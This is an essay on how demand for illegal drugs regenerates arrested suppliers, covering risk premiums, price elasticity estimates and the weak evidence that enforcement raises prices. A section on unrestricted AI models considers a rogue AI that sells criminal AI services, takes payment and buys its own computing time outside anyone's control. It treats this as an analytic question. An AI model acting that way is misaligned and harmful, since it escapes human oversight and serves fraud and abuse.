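# How demand for prohibited goods replaces the criminals who supply them, and whether it could sustain rogue AI

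## The claim that demand regenerates criminal suppliers

A prohibited good is a good or service, such as heroin, that people want to buy but that is a crime to produce or sell. Economists and criminologists have long argued that arresting the sellers does little by itself to end the trade, because the buyers remain and their money attracts new sellers. Most of the research concerns illegal drugs. The same reasoning may apply to artificial intelligence, since some people will pay for AI models that do what large companies' models won't do, and some of what they want is criminal. It may even apply to AI systems that nobody controls, which would need income to keep running.

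Richard Curtis, who studied New York's drug markets at the John Jay College of Criminal Justice, described a crack-selling crew to the committee that wrote the National Research Council's *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001). Two cousins ran the crew, which had twelve sellers. A seller typically received 120 vials, sold them at $5 each and kept 20 per cent, or $120 if he sold them all. Many of the sellers had only part-time legal jobs and were already trying to get more crack to sell. If the police arrested one, some of the others took over his hours, and his customers could keep buying from the same crew.

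The outcome was different when a boss was arrested. Some of his sellers then tried to join other crews, but only in the neighbourhood, because a seller who does not know the customers is more likely to be arrested, and one who does not know the boss may get a smaller cut. The committee expected the market to only partly replace such a crew. This account describes one crew, as one researcher remembered it in an interview, so we cannot generalise from it to other drug markets. It does illustrate the argument that demand replaces suppliers, and how that argument weakens when the person arrested is a boss.

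### Four links

Replacement is the entry or expansion of other sellers after the authorities remove one. The claim that demand brings it about rests on four links:

1. Buyers keep buying at a higher price.
2. The price covers the seller's risk.
3. Newcomers can enter the trade.
4. They can obtain the product, and the skill to make or sell it.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. Suppose the users in a town buy 1,000 doses a week at $10, spending $10,000. Enforcement pushes the price up by 20 per cent, to $12. If the elasticity is −0.5, they cut their purchases by 10 per cent, to 900 doses, and spend $10,800. If it is −1.5, they cut their purchases by 30 per cent, to 700 doses, and spend $8,400. Demand with an elasticity between 0 and −1 is called inelastic, and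 a higher price then raises total spending.

The National Research Council committee quoted estimates of the price elasticity of demand for cocaine that ran from −0.59 to −2.5. These figures are old, and the range is too wide to show whether higher prices raise or lower the trade's revenue. The committee also disputed the common view that addicts will pay any price. Some users will pay a great deal, but high prices can deter people from starting and can push older users who are tired of the life to quit.

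Replacement requires only that enough buyers remain, at a price sellers will accept, to make a removed seller's place worth taking. This can happen even when demand is elastic. Enforcement may then shrink the trade considerably, but new sellers may still serve what is left. Inelastic demand is more worrying because the remaining trade also takes in more money than before.

Part of the price of an illegal good, called the risk premium, compensates sellers for the risk of arrest, seizure and violence. Other people also endanger dealers, perhaps more than the police do, because a dealer cannot ask a court to enforce a debt or call the police when someone robs him. Sellers also bear avoidance costs, which are the money they spend and the efficiency they lose to escape detection. Some New York dealers, for instance, switched from selling on the street to taking telephone orders and making home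 deliveries.

If enforcement raises the risk, the price has to rise or some sellers will leave. Aziani (2026) explains in *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate*, a review of drug-policy scholar Peter Reuter's work, that the extra money mostly compensates sellers for the extra danger. The additional $800 a week in the spending example above therefore usually doesn't lure people into dealing, because sellers may be no better off than before once they subtract expected seizures, expected punishment and the cost of hiding.

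A new dealer steps in mainly because the arrest leaves customers without a supplier. Those customers are worth money to anyone who can serve them, and if the next seller faces no more risk than the last one did, the old price is enough to attract him. If the arrest convinces everyone that dealing has become more dangerous, the price must rise first. Demand stops drawing in replacements when sellers would want more than buyers will pay.

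Free entry means that newcomers can start selling whenever they expect to earn more than they could from their alternatives. Coca farming comes close to this. In the simplest competitive theory, the loss of one farm raises the price slightly, the higher price brings another farm into production, and output returns to its previous level. The National Research Council committee found this account plausible in some respects, because several countries had plenty of suitable land and labour and nothing obvious kept new growers out. But it thought that destroying crops in one country might deter growers in a neighbouring one, who may expect to lose their own fields next.

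Retail drug dealing in the United States also looks fairly open. Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor (2006), in *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*, cite a survey in which 86 per cent of federal drug prisoners and 92 per cent of state drug prisoners said they belonged to no organised group. Prisoners are not a representative sample of dealers, and some may have reasons to deny gang membership, but the figures are consistent with many people entering the trade independently. Enforcement can make the trade less open. Aziani points out that newcomers need trusted contacts, practical know-how and some protection against robbery, and that tougher policing tends to raise these requirements most for people who do not yet meet them. Established sellers may then sell more to make up for the dealers removed. This is also a form of replacement, and it happened in the cousins' crew, where nobody new had to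 be found.

A newcomer can replace a lost supplier only if he can get something to sell. Kilmer's *Stability and turbulence in illegal drug markets* notes that many drugs are easy to produce and that their high value for their weight makes them attractive to smugglers. But crack sellers depend on importers of powder cocaine, who are much harder to replace. High-level traffickers need contacts in the producing and transit countries and money for bribes, boats and planes, and few people have both. A single trade can therefore replace its sellers within days but its importers slowly or not at all.

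### How much the claim says

*On the Resilience of Illegal Drug Markets* (Bouchard, 2007) defines resilience as the ability of the people in a market to preserve existing levels of exchange despite outside pressure. A market can replace every arrested dealer and still fall short of this standard if replacement takes time and buyers find less for sale in the meantime. The National Research Council committee framed the question as whether enforcement removes people faster than the market adapts.

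The claim is also about additional enforcement, not whether prohibition has any effect. Illegal cocaine and heroin have sold for far more than comparable legal goods, and nearly all the researchers the committee surveyed attributed at least part of the difference to the ban and its enforcement. Someone can accept that and agree that the ban keeps consumption down, while doubting that another thousand arrests would lower it further.

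Sources differ on how strongly to doubt that enforcement has lasting effects. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2025), a research network, examined a set of major disruptions and found no case in which enforcement had a demonstrable lasting impact on drug markets, locally or globally. For example, after the police operation against Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service popular with traffickers, seizures jumped but the wider markets carried on. However, in 2001 the National Research Council committee complained that nobody had a valid way to count the drug dealers in a city, or reliable data on how much they sold. With such poor measurements, a real but moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. The committee concluded that the consequences of raising or lowering enforcement were unknown, which is a much weaker claim than that there are none.

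### Willing buyers and unwilling victims

None of this applies to crime in general. By the simplest calculation, imprisoning an offender for S years prevents λ × S offences, where λ is the number the offender would otherwise commit each year. Two years in prison for someone who would commit 100 offences a year prevents 200. This assumes that nobody else commits those offences instead. If other people commit a share r of them, prison prevents only λ × S × (1 − r).

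For a serial rapist, r is close to zero because there is no demand for his crimes that would draw in a replacement. It may be close to one for a street dealer. In *The Replacements*, Torres, D'Alessio and Stolzenberg (2021) likewise treat offender replacement as a feature mostly of drug selling, where a market exists.

The Department of Justice Canada's *A Typology of Profit-Driven Crimes* distinguishes predatory crimes from market-based ones. Predatory crimes, such as theft and extortion, take existing wealth from a victim against the victim's will. Market-based crimes supply new goods and services to customers who choose to pay. The typology also has a category for commercial crimes, in which a real business sells legal goods by illegal methods. A companion analysis, the department's *Economic and Organized Crime*, calls illegal markets almost always "demand driven" and the customer, in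 that sense, guiltier than the seller. That moral judgment is debatable, but removing an illegal seller leaves customers who still want to buy, while a thief's victims have no wish for a replacement.

Many offences combine the two kinds. In credit-card fraud, for example, stealing a card number is predatory, but selling it to another criminal is market-based, because the buyer wants it. Using the number to take someone's money is predatory again. Selling a tool for committing fraud is also market-based, because the buyer is willing even though the people he defrauds are not. The replacement argument can therefore apply to the toolmaker even though it fails for the fraud itself.

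### What people want from unrestricted AI

AI companies generally train their models to decline certain requests. An unrestricted model, which sellers also call uncensored, comes without the usual refusals. It often starts as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. There are at least three kinds of demand for unrestricted models, and some fit the drug analogy better than others.

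Many of the requests that mainstream models refuse are lawful. A novelist may want a brutal scene, or a security engineer may want to test her own network by attacking it. Selling an unrestricted model for such purposes does not make it a prohibited good. Its seller need not charge extra for the risk of prison, and if he closes down, a rival picks up his customers through ordinary competition. Widespread use of uncensored models would therefore be weak evidence of a large criminal market.

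Other buyers want help with crime. A criminal AI service sells access to an AI model marketed for fraud, hacking or other offences, and it resembles the sale of stolen card numbers. Unlike a drug user, the buyer wants the product for what it earns him, so he has little reason to pay more than it adds to his takings, and he will drop it if a free model works as well. Elasticities estimated for heroin or cocaine are therefore a poor guide to how he would respond to a higher price.

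Finally, some buyers want illegal sexual images, such as images of children or fake nudes of real people who never agreed to them. These buyers want the product itself, as drug users do, but the trade also has victims. The Department of Justice Canada typology classifies forced prostitution, where buyer and seller are willing but the person whose services they trade is not, as both a market-based crime and a predatory crime. That seems right for these images too. Harm to victims strengthens the case for a ban, but people still want to buy the images.

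The demand is hard to measure because the same model can serve all these customers, and download counts don't distinguish novelists from fraudsters.

Ordinarily a person rents out access to a criminal AI tool, collects the money and risks arrest. An AI system could in principle be the seller instead, finding customers, taking payment and buying its own computing time. If it operated outside the control of any person or organisation, it would be a rogue AI. Software cannot be imprisoned, so the premium that human dealers charge for the risk of arrest has no exact counterpart. The system would still have to break even, with expected income at least covering its running costs, and it would have to win customers from human sellers offering much the same thing. Strong demand for criminal AI tools would not by itself show that any AI system could support itself by meeting that demand.

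For drugs, the evidence on the four links comes from economic models, statistical estimates of demand and price, studies of what happens after arrests, and cases where supply collapsed or became legal. Online criminal markets add records from before and after takedowns, in which the authorities seize or close a market or service. The evidence on AI is more recent, and much of it comes from measurements of the services on sale and of early attempts to ban some of them.

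## Economic models of a prohibited market

The standard economic account of drug enforcement comes from *Risks and Prices* (1986), an essay by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman. In their account, people in the drug trade earn extra pay for the risks they take, which is also the usual explanation of why miners and deep-sea divers earn more than construction workers who do similar jobs in safer places. Customers pay this risk premium through higher prices.

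The argument assumes that people sell drugs to make money and that almost anyone can start. Caulkins and MacCoun (2003), in *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction*, put it as an equation:

return on dealing = sales revenue − cost of the drugs − ordinary business costs − money value of the risks

Newcomers enter the drug trade until its return, adjusted for risk, is no better than what they could get elsewhere. Ordinary business costs are small, so most of a dealer's mark-up compensates for risk, and the mark-up has to grow if the police make dealing riskier. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) liken enforcement to a tax. If the authorities regularly seize a third of all drugs, traffickers will ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that reaches a customer, and customers will pay for the half-kilogram that was seized.

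After accounting for risk, street dealers in Washington, DC, in the late 1980s earned roughly as much per hour from selling drugs as from legal work. A regular seller made about $27,000 a year after paying for his drugs. He also ran a 7 per cent risk of serious injury, a 1.4 per cent risk of death and a 22 per cent risk of a prison term averaging 18 months. Reuter, MacCoun and Murphy, whose estimates Caulkins and MacCoun use, valued these risks at about $21,500 a year. That leaves $5,500, or $6.65 an hour, while dealers who also had legal jobs typically earned $7 an hour in them. The close match depends on guesses about how much money a dealer would accept for risking his life.

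Caulkins and Reuter also give a breakdown of the retail price of cocaine in 1990:

| Component | Share of retail price |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Retail labour | 13% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Seizure of drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and inventory | about 2% |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
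| Compensation for physical risk | 33% |

The figure for physical risk comes from Washington at a very violent time and may be much lower elsewhere. But nearly all the cost of importing is compensation for risk. A courier firm would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while a kilogram of cocaine rose in price by about $13,500 on the same journey.

Most of the mark-up nevertheless arises on the street. Suppose a smuggler wants $5 million a year for his risks and a street dealer wants only $50,000. If the smuggler moves 500 kilograms a year, he adds $10 to the price of each gram. If the dealer sells half a kilogram a year, he adds $100 per gram.

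This is why Reuter and Kleiman expected more risk for importers to have only a modest effect on retail prices. If heroin costs $50 a gram at the border and $500 on the street, a 50 per cent rise in the import price adds $25, or 5 per cent, to the street price. But some of a dealer's costs, such as employee theft, depend on the drug's value rather than its weight. If all costs behaved that way, the street price would also rise by 50 per cent, to $750. Caulkins and Reuter treat the size of the effect as unresolved. This matters for the replacement argument because importers are the hardest suppliers to replace, and losing them would hurt buyers much more if the whole percentage increase passed down the chain.

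### A formula for the price

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) made the idea precise in *The Market for Illegal Goods*. Let c be the cost of supplying a dose legally. An illegal seller also bears an avoidance cost, A, for each dose, which includes the cost of doing business without courts to enforce his contracts. If the authorities catch him, which happens with probability p, they confiscate the dose and impose a penalty, F. This can be a fine or the amount of money he would consider equivalent to his prison term.

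For every dose he sends out, the seller spends c + A and expects to pay pF in penalties. Only a share 1 − p of the doses gets through, so his cost for each dose sold is

(c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

The formula becomes simpler with the odds of capture, v = p/(1 − p), in place of the probability. Since 1/(1 − p) equals 1 + v, the cost is (c + A)(1 + v) + vF. Competition pushes the price, P, down to that level:

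P = (c + A)(1 + v) + vF

Suppose c is $10, A is $20, F is $250 and the chance of capture is 0.2, which makes the odds 0.25. Then P = 30 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 250 = $100. Of this, $10 is the legal cost. Prohibition adds the other $90, of which $20 pays for avoidance, $7.50 replaces confiscated doses and $62.50 covers expected penalties.

If the government doubles the penalty to $500 and avoidance costs stay the same, the price rises to 37.50 + 125 = $162.50. In practice it would probably rise by less, because a larger penalty gives a dealer more reason to spend money on hiding. Becker and colleagues assume that he chooses the A that minimizes his total cost, so he will hide more only if that costs less than bearing the extra risk.

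### Spending and profit

Let e be the price elasticity of demand. For small changes,

percentage change in spending = (1 + e) × percentage change in cost

The doubled penalty raises the price by 62.5 per cent, which is too much for this approximation. If the elasticity stays at −0.5 throughout that rise, buyers will cut their purchases from 1,000 doses a week to about 784, and their spending will rise by about 27 per cent, from $100,000 to roughly $127,500. If it stays at −1.5, they will buy about 483 doses and spend about 22 per cent less than before. Becker and colleagues put the typical estimate for illegal drugs at about −0.5, but warn that none of the estimates is reliable.

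In this model, sellers' costs equal buyers' total spending. When demand is inelastic, tougher enforcement therefore makes the drug trade use more resources to supply fewer drugs. Those resources include some ordinary work, but much of the total is hiding, lost stock and years in prison.

A common mistake is to conclude that tougher penalties make dealing more profitable on average. In the example, a seller who escapes at the original price makes $70 on a dose, because he receives $100 and has spent $30. A seller who gets caught loses his $30 and suffers a $250 penalty. The average is 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 280, which is zero. After the penalty doubles, the seller who escapes makes $132.50 and the one who gets caught loses $530, and the average is still zero. Free entry keeps it there. (Zero profit here still includes normal pay for the dealer's time.)

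The dealers who escape do become much richer, and they are the ones people see. Caulkins and Reuter worry that these dealers are bad role models for young people with few legal prospects. Becker and colleagues think the dealers' money helps explain why traffickers can corrupt governments and some find it worthwhile to kill police officers and competitors.

The model assumes that other people take over from arrested sellers, by combining free entry with a constant cost per dose, so its results are not evidence that this happens. Whether real markets come close to these assumptions is an empirical question.

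Becker and colleagues relax the assumption that all sellers have the same costs. Some illegal sellers will be more efficient than others. When the United States banned alcohol, for example, most of the legal producers left the business, and firms that were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. The price then depends on the highest-cost seller whom buyers still need. This implies that police who want to raise the price should pursue small, young and financially weak suppliers, because pursuing the big, efficient ones mostly reduces their profits.

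This is hard to reconcile with the New York crack crew, whose customers stood to lose more from the arrest of a boss than of a seller. The model treats enforcement as an added cost on each dose and does not account for a boss whose contacts and organisation disappear when he is arrested.

### When a ban is worth its cost

Drug use can harm people other than the user, so a dose may be worth less to society than to its buyer. Economists usually think such a gap justifies at least some reduction in consumption. Becker and colleagues argue that when demand is inelastic, the gap justifies a ban only if it is very large.

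Suppose people legally buy 1,000 doses at $10 each, and the price elasticity of demand is −0.5. A little enforcement raises the price by 2 per cent, to $10.20, and sales fall by 1 per cent, to 990. Buyers now spend $10,098 instead of $10,000, so suppliers are using up about $98 more to deliver 10 fewer doses, or nearly $10 for each dose prevented. Buyers also lose doses worth about $10 each to them. Even if police and prisons cost nothing, preventing a dose is therefore worthwhile only if the dose would have done more than about $20 of harm to other people.

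In general, prohibition is justified only if the social value of one more dose, meaning its value to the user minus the harm to others, is less than P(1 + 1/e), where P is the price and e is the elasticity of demand. This formula gives the change in total spending when sales rise by one dose. At a price of $10 and an elasticity of −0.5, it equals −$10. At an elasticity of −1.5, it equals about $3.33, so if a dose is worth its $10 price to the user, harm of more than about $6.67 a dose would justify a ban. When demand is inelastic, prohibition can be justified only if the good harms others more than it benefits its users, and by a large enough margin.

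This sum counts an addict's willingness to pay as a benefit, which will seem wrong to anyone who thinks addiction distorts people's choices. Some goods satisfy the condition easily, such as sexual images of real children, because few people would say that their value to buyers should count against the harm to the children.

Becker and colleagues prefer legalising and taxing a good where possible, because a tax moves money to the government instead of using it up. They compare the tax with the best ban a government could run. Suppose this ban produces the $100 price in the worked example. The government could instead legalise sales with a tax of $89 a dose, and threaten untaxed sellers with the same enforcement as before. Legal sellers would charge $99. Underground sellers would still have costs of $100, so they would lose their customers. Consumption would hardly change, but the government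 would collect $89 on each dose and have few illegal sellers left to catch and imprison. If it also made underground selling riskier, it could set a higher tax and reduce consumption below the level under the ban.

The proof assumes that legalisation would not make many more people want the drug and that the government could keep up the threat against untaxed sellers. Either assumption may fail. The paper acknowledges that the evidence on the first is unclear. On the second, the economists Glaeser and Shleifer, whose work it discusses, had pointed out that the drugs themselves are evidence of a crime under a ban, while under a tax the police have to prove that nobody paid it. A tax is also no substitute for a ban when every dose does more harm than good. If enforcement cost nothing, the ideal policy for such a drug would leave no legal sales.

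Campaigns that persuade people not to want the drug avoid this difficulty because they reduce sales without raising sellers' costs. By Becker and colleagues' reasoning, campaigns can be worthwhile even where demand is too inelastic for enforcement to make sense, provided they do persuade people.

### How markets tip

So far the models compare one settled market with another. They fit poorly with the 1980s, when American cocaine prices fell sharply even as the government imprisoned many more dealers. Reuter, in *On the Need for Dynamic Models of Drug Markets*, concedes that his own framework does not easily explain this.

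Part of the answer may be what Kleiman called enforcement swamping. A seller's risk depends on how much enforcement there is per seller, so it falls if the market grows faster than the police effort. If the number of sellers in the worked example doubles while the police catch no more people than before, the chance of capture drops from 0.2 to 0.1 and the price falls from $100 to about $61. The lower price brings in more buyers, who support more sellers, and the risk to each seller falls again. Supply therefore gets cheaper as the market grows, when it would normally get more expensive.

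Caulkins and Reuter suggest that such feedback gives many drug markets more than one stable size. When few people use a drug, the market tends to stay small because buyers and sellers struggle to find each other, using the drug carries a stigma, and the police can concentrate on a handful of dealers. Once the drug is common, the market tends to stay large because most users know several sellers, so adding or removing one makes no difference. Between these two sizes is a tipping point, beyond which a small market will grow into a large one on its own. In most models, the tipping point is at perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the market's eventual size.

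Arrests may also disrupt supply more while a market is growing. People mostly learn importing and wholesale dealing by working with someone already in the business, so the number of high-level dealers can grow only as fast as existing ones train others. If the number of users grows by 10 per cent a month and wholesale capacity by 5 per cent, each wholesaler has about 75 per cent more demand to meet after a year. If the police then arrest one of them, the others may be unable to supply his customers, whereas in a mature market they could order more. A mature market also has a steady stream of former dealers leaving prison, many of whom cannot find legal work and are ready to replace those who have just been imprisoned.

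Replacement would then depend on the age and size of a market as well as on demand. This could matter for criminal AI services, which are much newer than the cocaine trade, if new sellers also have to learn from existing ones.

Caulkins and Reuter acknowledge that the evidence for tipping is thin, partly because markets that never formed leave very little data. Methamphetamine was popular on the West Coast of the United States years before it became common in Missouri. It seems unlikely that Missourians had different tastes, so enforcement may have delayed the drug's spread there by a decade, but we can't observe what would have happened in the 1990s without it. Drugs such as PCP and GHB have stayed fairly rare, either because the police kept those markets small or because fewer people like the drugs.

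Governments have hardly ever shrunk a mass market permanently. Two examples are communist China's suppression of opium in the 1950s and, on the production side, a steep fall in opium growing in Myanmar between 1998 and 2007. Both involved a degree of coercion that no democracy would accept. Local crackdowns have often pushed dealers from street corners into discreet sales without much changing how much people use.

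Caulkins and Reuter conclude that governments should work hard to keep small markets small, try to slow growing ones, and settle for moderate enforcement against established ones. They suggest that the United States could halve its 500,000 drug prisoners without much effect on drug use. That recommendation depends less on tipping than on their view that a ban with basic enforcement already produces most of the price increase.

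### Dealers who misjudge the risk

Falling prices might also mean that dealers do not weigh risks as the models assume. Caulkins and MacCoun point out that nobody signs up to sell drugs for a year. A new dealer decides whether to buy one batch, divide it up and sell it, which takes between a few hours and a week. On their figures, he makes $450 from one cycle and has a better than 99 per cent chance of avoiding arrest and death. Someone who sells for a year goes through about 60 cycles and makes $27,000, but has only a 64 per cent chance of avoiding both. Many people who would refuse to sell for a year at those odds might agree to a single cycle, and then agree to another the following week.

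Experience then misleads them, because about nine in ten new dealers sell for three months without incident and may conclude that they are good at it. By then they are used to the money, so quitting feels like a loss, and people tend to take bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They may also see too few arrests to judge the risk. The police often use one arrested dealer to find his associates, so arrests come in clusters, and a dealer outside those clusters may know hardly anyone who has gone to prison.

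Ordinary firms that misjudge their costs go bankrupt, but a dealer may not. Suppose the dealer in the worked example thinks his chance of capture is 0.1 when it is really 0.2. He will accept a price of about $61, at which he loses an average of $31 a dose. Nearly all of that loss comes from a penalty he has not yet received. Until he is caught, he makes $31 in cash on every dose and has no reason to think anything is wrong.

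If many dealers are like this, longer sentences will raise prices less than the formula implies, and arrested sellers will be easier to replace, since newcomers will take the job for less than it is worth. But in experiments people also dislike losses intensely and exaggerate small probabilities, which should deter them from dealing. Caulkins and MacCoun report that a person who exaggerated small risks in the usual way would refuse to deal in all of their examples. They answer that some people probably treat a tiny risk of death as zero, and that a market needs only some people to be undeterred. This is plausible, and they claim no more than that, but they have no estimate of how far real dealers depart from the simple model.

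### Violence, and the limits of theory

Enforcement may make a drug market more violent for several reasons. When the police remove an established dealer, others may fight over his territory. Longer sentences give dealers more reason to silence informants. If demand is inelastic, enforcement also raises sellers' revenue, which gives them more money to fight over. *Violence in Illicit Markets* (Prieger and Kulick, 2014) examined this last reason with a set of models in which violence rises whenever sellers' revenue does.

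In a competitive market with inelastic demand, enforcement against sellers raises revenue and therefore violence. If each seller has his own turf and buyers spend a fixed share of their income on the drug, enforcement doesn't change revenue, but only because the assumption about buyers guarantees it. In a market with a few large suppliers, each holds back supply to keep the price up, and together they raise it to a level where demand is elastic. Enforcement that raises the price further reduces their revenue and therefore violence.

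The last model looks wrong for most drugs. Becker and colleagues note that a monopolist would never set a price at which demand was still inelastic, because he could earn more by charging more and selling less. If the elasticity is about −0.5, no single organisation controls the price. But the three models predict quite different revenues, and all of them are respectable economics. Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor even have a model in which removing the most violent dealers can lower the price.

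Prieger and Kulick show that enforcement against buyers can reduce revenue even when demand is inelastic. Suppose that, instead of doubling the penalty for sellers, the government makes buying risky enough to deter people as much as a price rise of $62.50 a dose would. Buyers now act as if the price were $162.50, and with an elasticity of −0.5 they again cut their purchases from 1,000 doses to about 784, but they still pay sellers only $100 a dose. Sellers' revenue falls by about 22 per cent, whereas doubling the penalty for sellers would have raised it by 27 per cent. Anything that makes a drug harder to find has a similar effect, because dealers earn nothing from the time buyers spend looking for them.

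The tobacco company Altria funded the study under a contract. The study's main application is to a ban on menthol cigarettes, which Altria had an obvious interest in opposing. The authors say Altria had no editorial control. They conclude that enforcing such a ban would probably increase violence, although legal electronic cigarettes might prevent this by giving smokers an alternative. The mathematics does not depend on who paid for it, but the choice of a competitive model for cigarettes is a matter of judgment.

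Researchers cannot work out from theory how elastic demand is, how many people would take an arrested seller's place, how much risk sellers believe they face, or even whether more enforcement raises prices in practice. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed a small and flawed set of studies and found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices once a ban is in place. A falling price could mean that enforcement achieved nothing, or that it kept the price from falling even further as sellers became more efficient or the market grew. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare markets that differ in little besides enforcement.

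## Statistical estimates of demand and of enforcement's effect on price

To apply these models, researchers need to know how much less people buy when a drug's price rises, and how much that price rises when enforcement gets tougher. Becker and colleagues used a price elasticity of −0.5. Most published estimates suggest that buyers respond more than that. Evidence that extra enforcement raises prices at all is much harder to find.

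### Measuring what buyers do

Nobody keeps sales records for illegal heroin, so researchers use other data. Many use surveys that ask people whether they have taken a drug in the past month or year, and compare the answers across places and years with different prices. Household surveys tend to miss the heaviest users, some of whom are homeless. Drug tests of arrestees reach more of them, but a positive test shows only that someone has used a drug recently, not how much. Other researchers interview regular users about what they bought and paid, or ask how much they would buy at a series of hypothetical prices. A few use official sales records from colonial Asia, where opium was legal.

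The surveys and drug tests mostly measure participation, meaning whether people use a drug at all. Suppose a 10 per cent price rise leads 3 out of 100 users to quit and the other 97 to buy 5 per cent less. The participation elasticity is −0.3 and the elasticity among continuing users is −0.5. If everyone bought the same amount to begin with, total purchases fall by nearly 8 per cent, but a researcher who counts only users will record a fall of 3 per cent.

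Experiments with imaginary prices have the opposite problem, because people can say they would cut down without having to do it. *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs* (Payne, Manning and colleagues, 2020), a review of 35 studies, found that experiments generally produce larger elasticities than records of actual behaviour. For American marijuana, two experiments gave −1.75 and −1.37, while prices and quantities that buyers reported online gave −0.67 to −0.79. But Olmstead and colleagues found an elasticity of −0.8 both in daily purchase data from 120 regular heroin users in the United States and in experimental data.

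### What the estimates show

The best-known summary is a 2014 meta-analysis by the economist Craig Gallet, which combined 462 estimates from 42 studies. According to Payne and colleagues, it put the overall elasticity at −0.33, while their own estimate was −0.9. The estimates differ mainly because about half of Gallet's studies measured participation, which usually responds less to price. Payne and colleagues excluded those studies, added 12 newer ones, and took the median estimate from each study for each drug. The medians across studies in this table come from the individual figures they list.

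| Drug | Studies | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin and opium | 19 | −0.94 | −0.90 | −0.22 to −2.11 |
| Cocaine | 9 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −0.10 to −2.44 |
| Marijuana | 11 | −0.79 | −0.65 | −0.05 to −1.90 |
| Methamphetamine and amphetamine | 5 | −1.08 | −1.66 | +0.51 to −2.21 |

Becker and colleagues' −0.5 therefore describes the typical cocaine study well, and a single British estimate of −2.44 accounts for much of the difference between cocaine's mean and median. For heroin, −0.5 seems to understate how strongly demand responds to price. Of the 44 figures behind the table, 30 show a stronger response than −0.5, but only 14 show elastic demand.

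In the earlier example of a doubled penalty, buyers with an elasticity of −0.5 spent 27 per cent more in total. With an elasticity of −0.9, they would cut their purchases from 1,000 doses to about 646 and spend only 5 per cent more. A ban would also be easier to justify, because the harm to others needed to warrant preventing a $10 dose falls from about $20 to about $11.

Demand also seems to become more elastic with time. Payne and colleagues agree with Gallet on this, but give no separate averages for the short and long run. Kuziemko and Levitt (2004), in *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders*, report that long-run estimates for opium and cocaine are typically between −1.0 and −1.8, but they also cite figures of −0.2 to −0.3 for heroin. Payne and colleagues' review includes three of the same opium and cocaine studies, at −0.37, −0.85 and −0.93. Its figures are probably closer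 to zero because it uses the median of all the estimates in each study, including short-run ones. If the long-run figures are right, a lasting price rise would increase sellers' revenue at first but reduce it later, as some users quit and fewer people start.

Payne and colleagues' average covers only people who keep using, so it understates the full response to price. The understatement may be small, because people who quit or never start would tend to be light users. Caulkins and Reuter cite official estimates that heavy users account for 84 per cent of American spending on cocaine and 93 per cent on heroin.

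Differences between countries are hard to interpret. Heroin users appear much more sensitive to price in Australia (average elasticity −1.92) than in the United States (−0.79), but both Australian studies used experiments, so the gap may reflect a difference in method more than a difference in users.

### Hidden prices and varying purity

Dealers usually sell for round sums such as $10 or $20, because making change takes time and attracts attention. When drugs are scarce, they often keep the price of a bag the same and put less of the drug in it.

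Suppose a man buys ten $20 bags of heroin a week and their purity falls from 50 to 40 per cent. If he keeps buying ten bags, he still spends $200, but he gets 20 per cent less heroin and pays 25 per cent more per pure gram. A researcher who knew the purity would estimate his price elasticity of demand at about −1, but one who recorded only bags and dollars would see no change in price or quantity.

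Researchers therefore prefer the price per pure gram, but buyers often don't know it. Reuter and Caulkins, in *Purity, price and production*, an undated draft, point out that a user cannot measure purity when he buys and may still be unsure after taking the drug. Even wholesale buyers sometimes test purity only by having someone snort a little. If buyers respond to the purity they expect, a price based on laboratory tests is only a rough measure of the price that influenced them. Errors of this kind usually pull the estimated elasticity towards zero.

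Other errors pull the estimated elasticity towards −1. Researchers sometimes estimate how much of a drug people consumed by dividing their spending by its price. If they overestimate the price, they underestimate the quantity, so people seem to have bought less because the drug was expensive. Kuziemko and Levitt warn that the standard estimates of American cocaine consumption may have this fault.

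A third difficulty is that demand also affects price. If a drug becomes more popular or its quality improves, both its price and its sales may rise. The table's one positive figure, +0.51 for methamphetamine in the United States, comes from a study that did not adjust for purity, so it is more likely that the drug had improved than that people bought more because it cost more.

Most American price data come from undercover purchases by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), whose agents don't buy a random sample of drugs and may pay more than regular customers do. The purity of heroin also varies a lot between cities. It has been consistently higher in New York than in Chicago, so a gram at the same price can be a much better deal in New York.

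Because these errors push in different directions, the average of −0.9 is less precise than it looks. It is good evidence that drug users respond to price, but weak evidence that demand is slightly inelastic.

### More prisoners and cheaper drugs

Even if buyers respond strongly to price, enforcement against sellers can reduce purchases through price only if it makes drugs more expensive. Recent U.S. history gives little reason to expect that it will.

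| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Drug offenders in state and federal prisons | 1980–2000 | From about 24,000 to nearly 400,000 |
| Cocaine and heroin prices, adjusted for purity | 1980–2000 | Down about 80% |
| A cocaine seller's risk of prison | 1985–2005 | Probably up more than fivefold |
| Cocaine price, adjusted for purity | 1985–2005 | Down about 75% |

The prison figures come from Kuziemko and Levitt, the 1980–2000 prices from Reuter and Caulkins, and the other two rows from Caulkins and Reuter's later review of the evidence. Cocaine prices fell most steeply in the 1980s, changed little in the 1990s, and fell by roughly another 25 per cent between 2000 and 2007, when the series ends.

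Enforcement swamping may explain part of the early fall in prices, because the cocaine market may have grown faster than the number of prisoners in the early 1980s. It does not explain prices in later years. Between 1988 and 2000, the number of frequent cocaine users fell by between a third and a half, and the number of frequent heroin users fell by about a third. Unless there were far more dealers per user, the risk to each dealer must have risen sharply.

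Falling demand does not convincingly explain the fall in cocaine's price either. Demand probably weakened after 1988, but the price fell fastest in the early and middle 1980s, when demand was probably growing.

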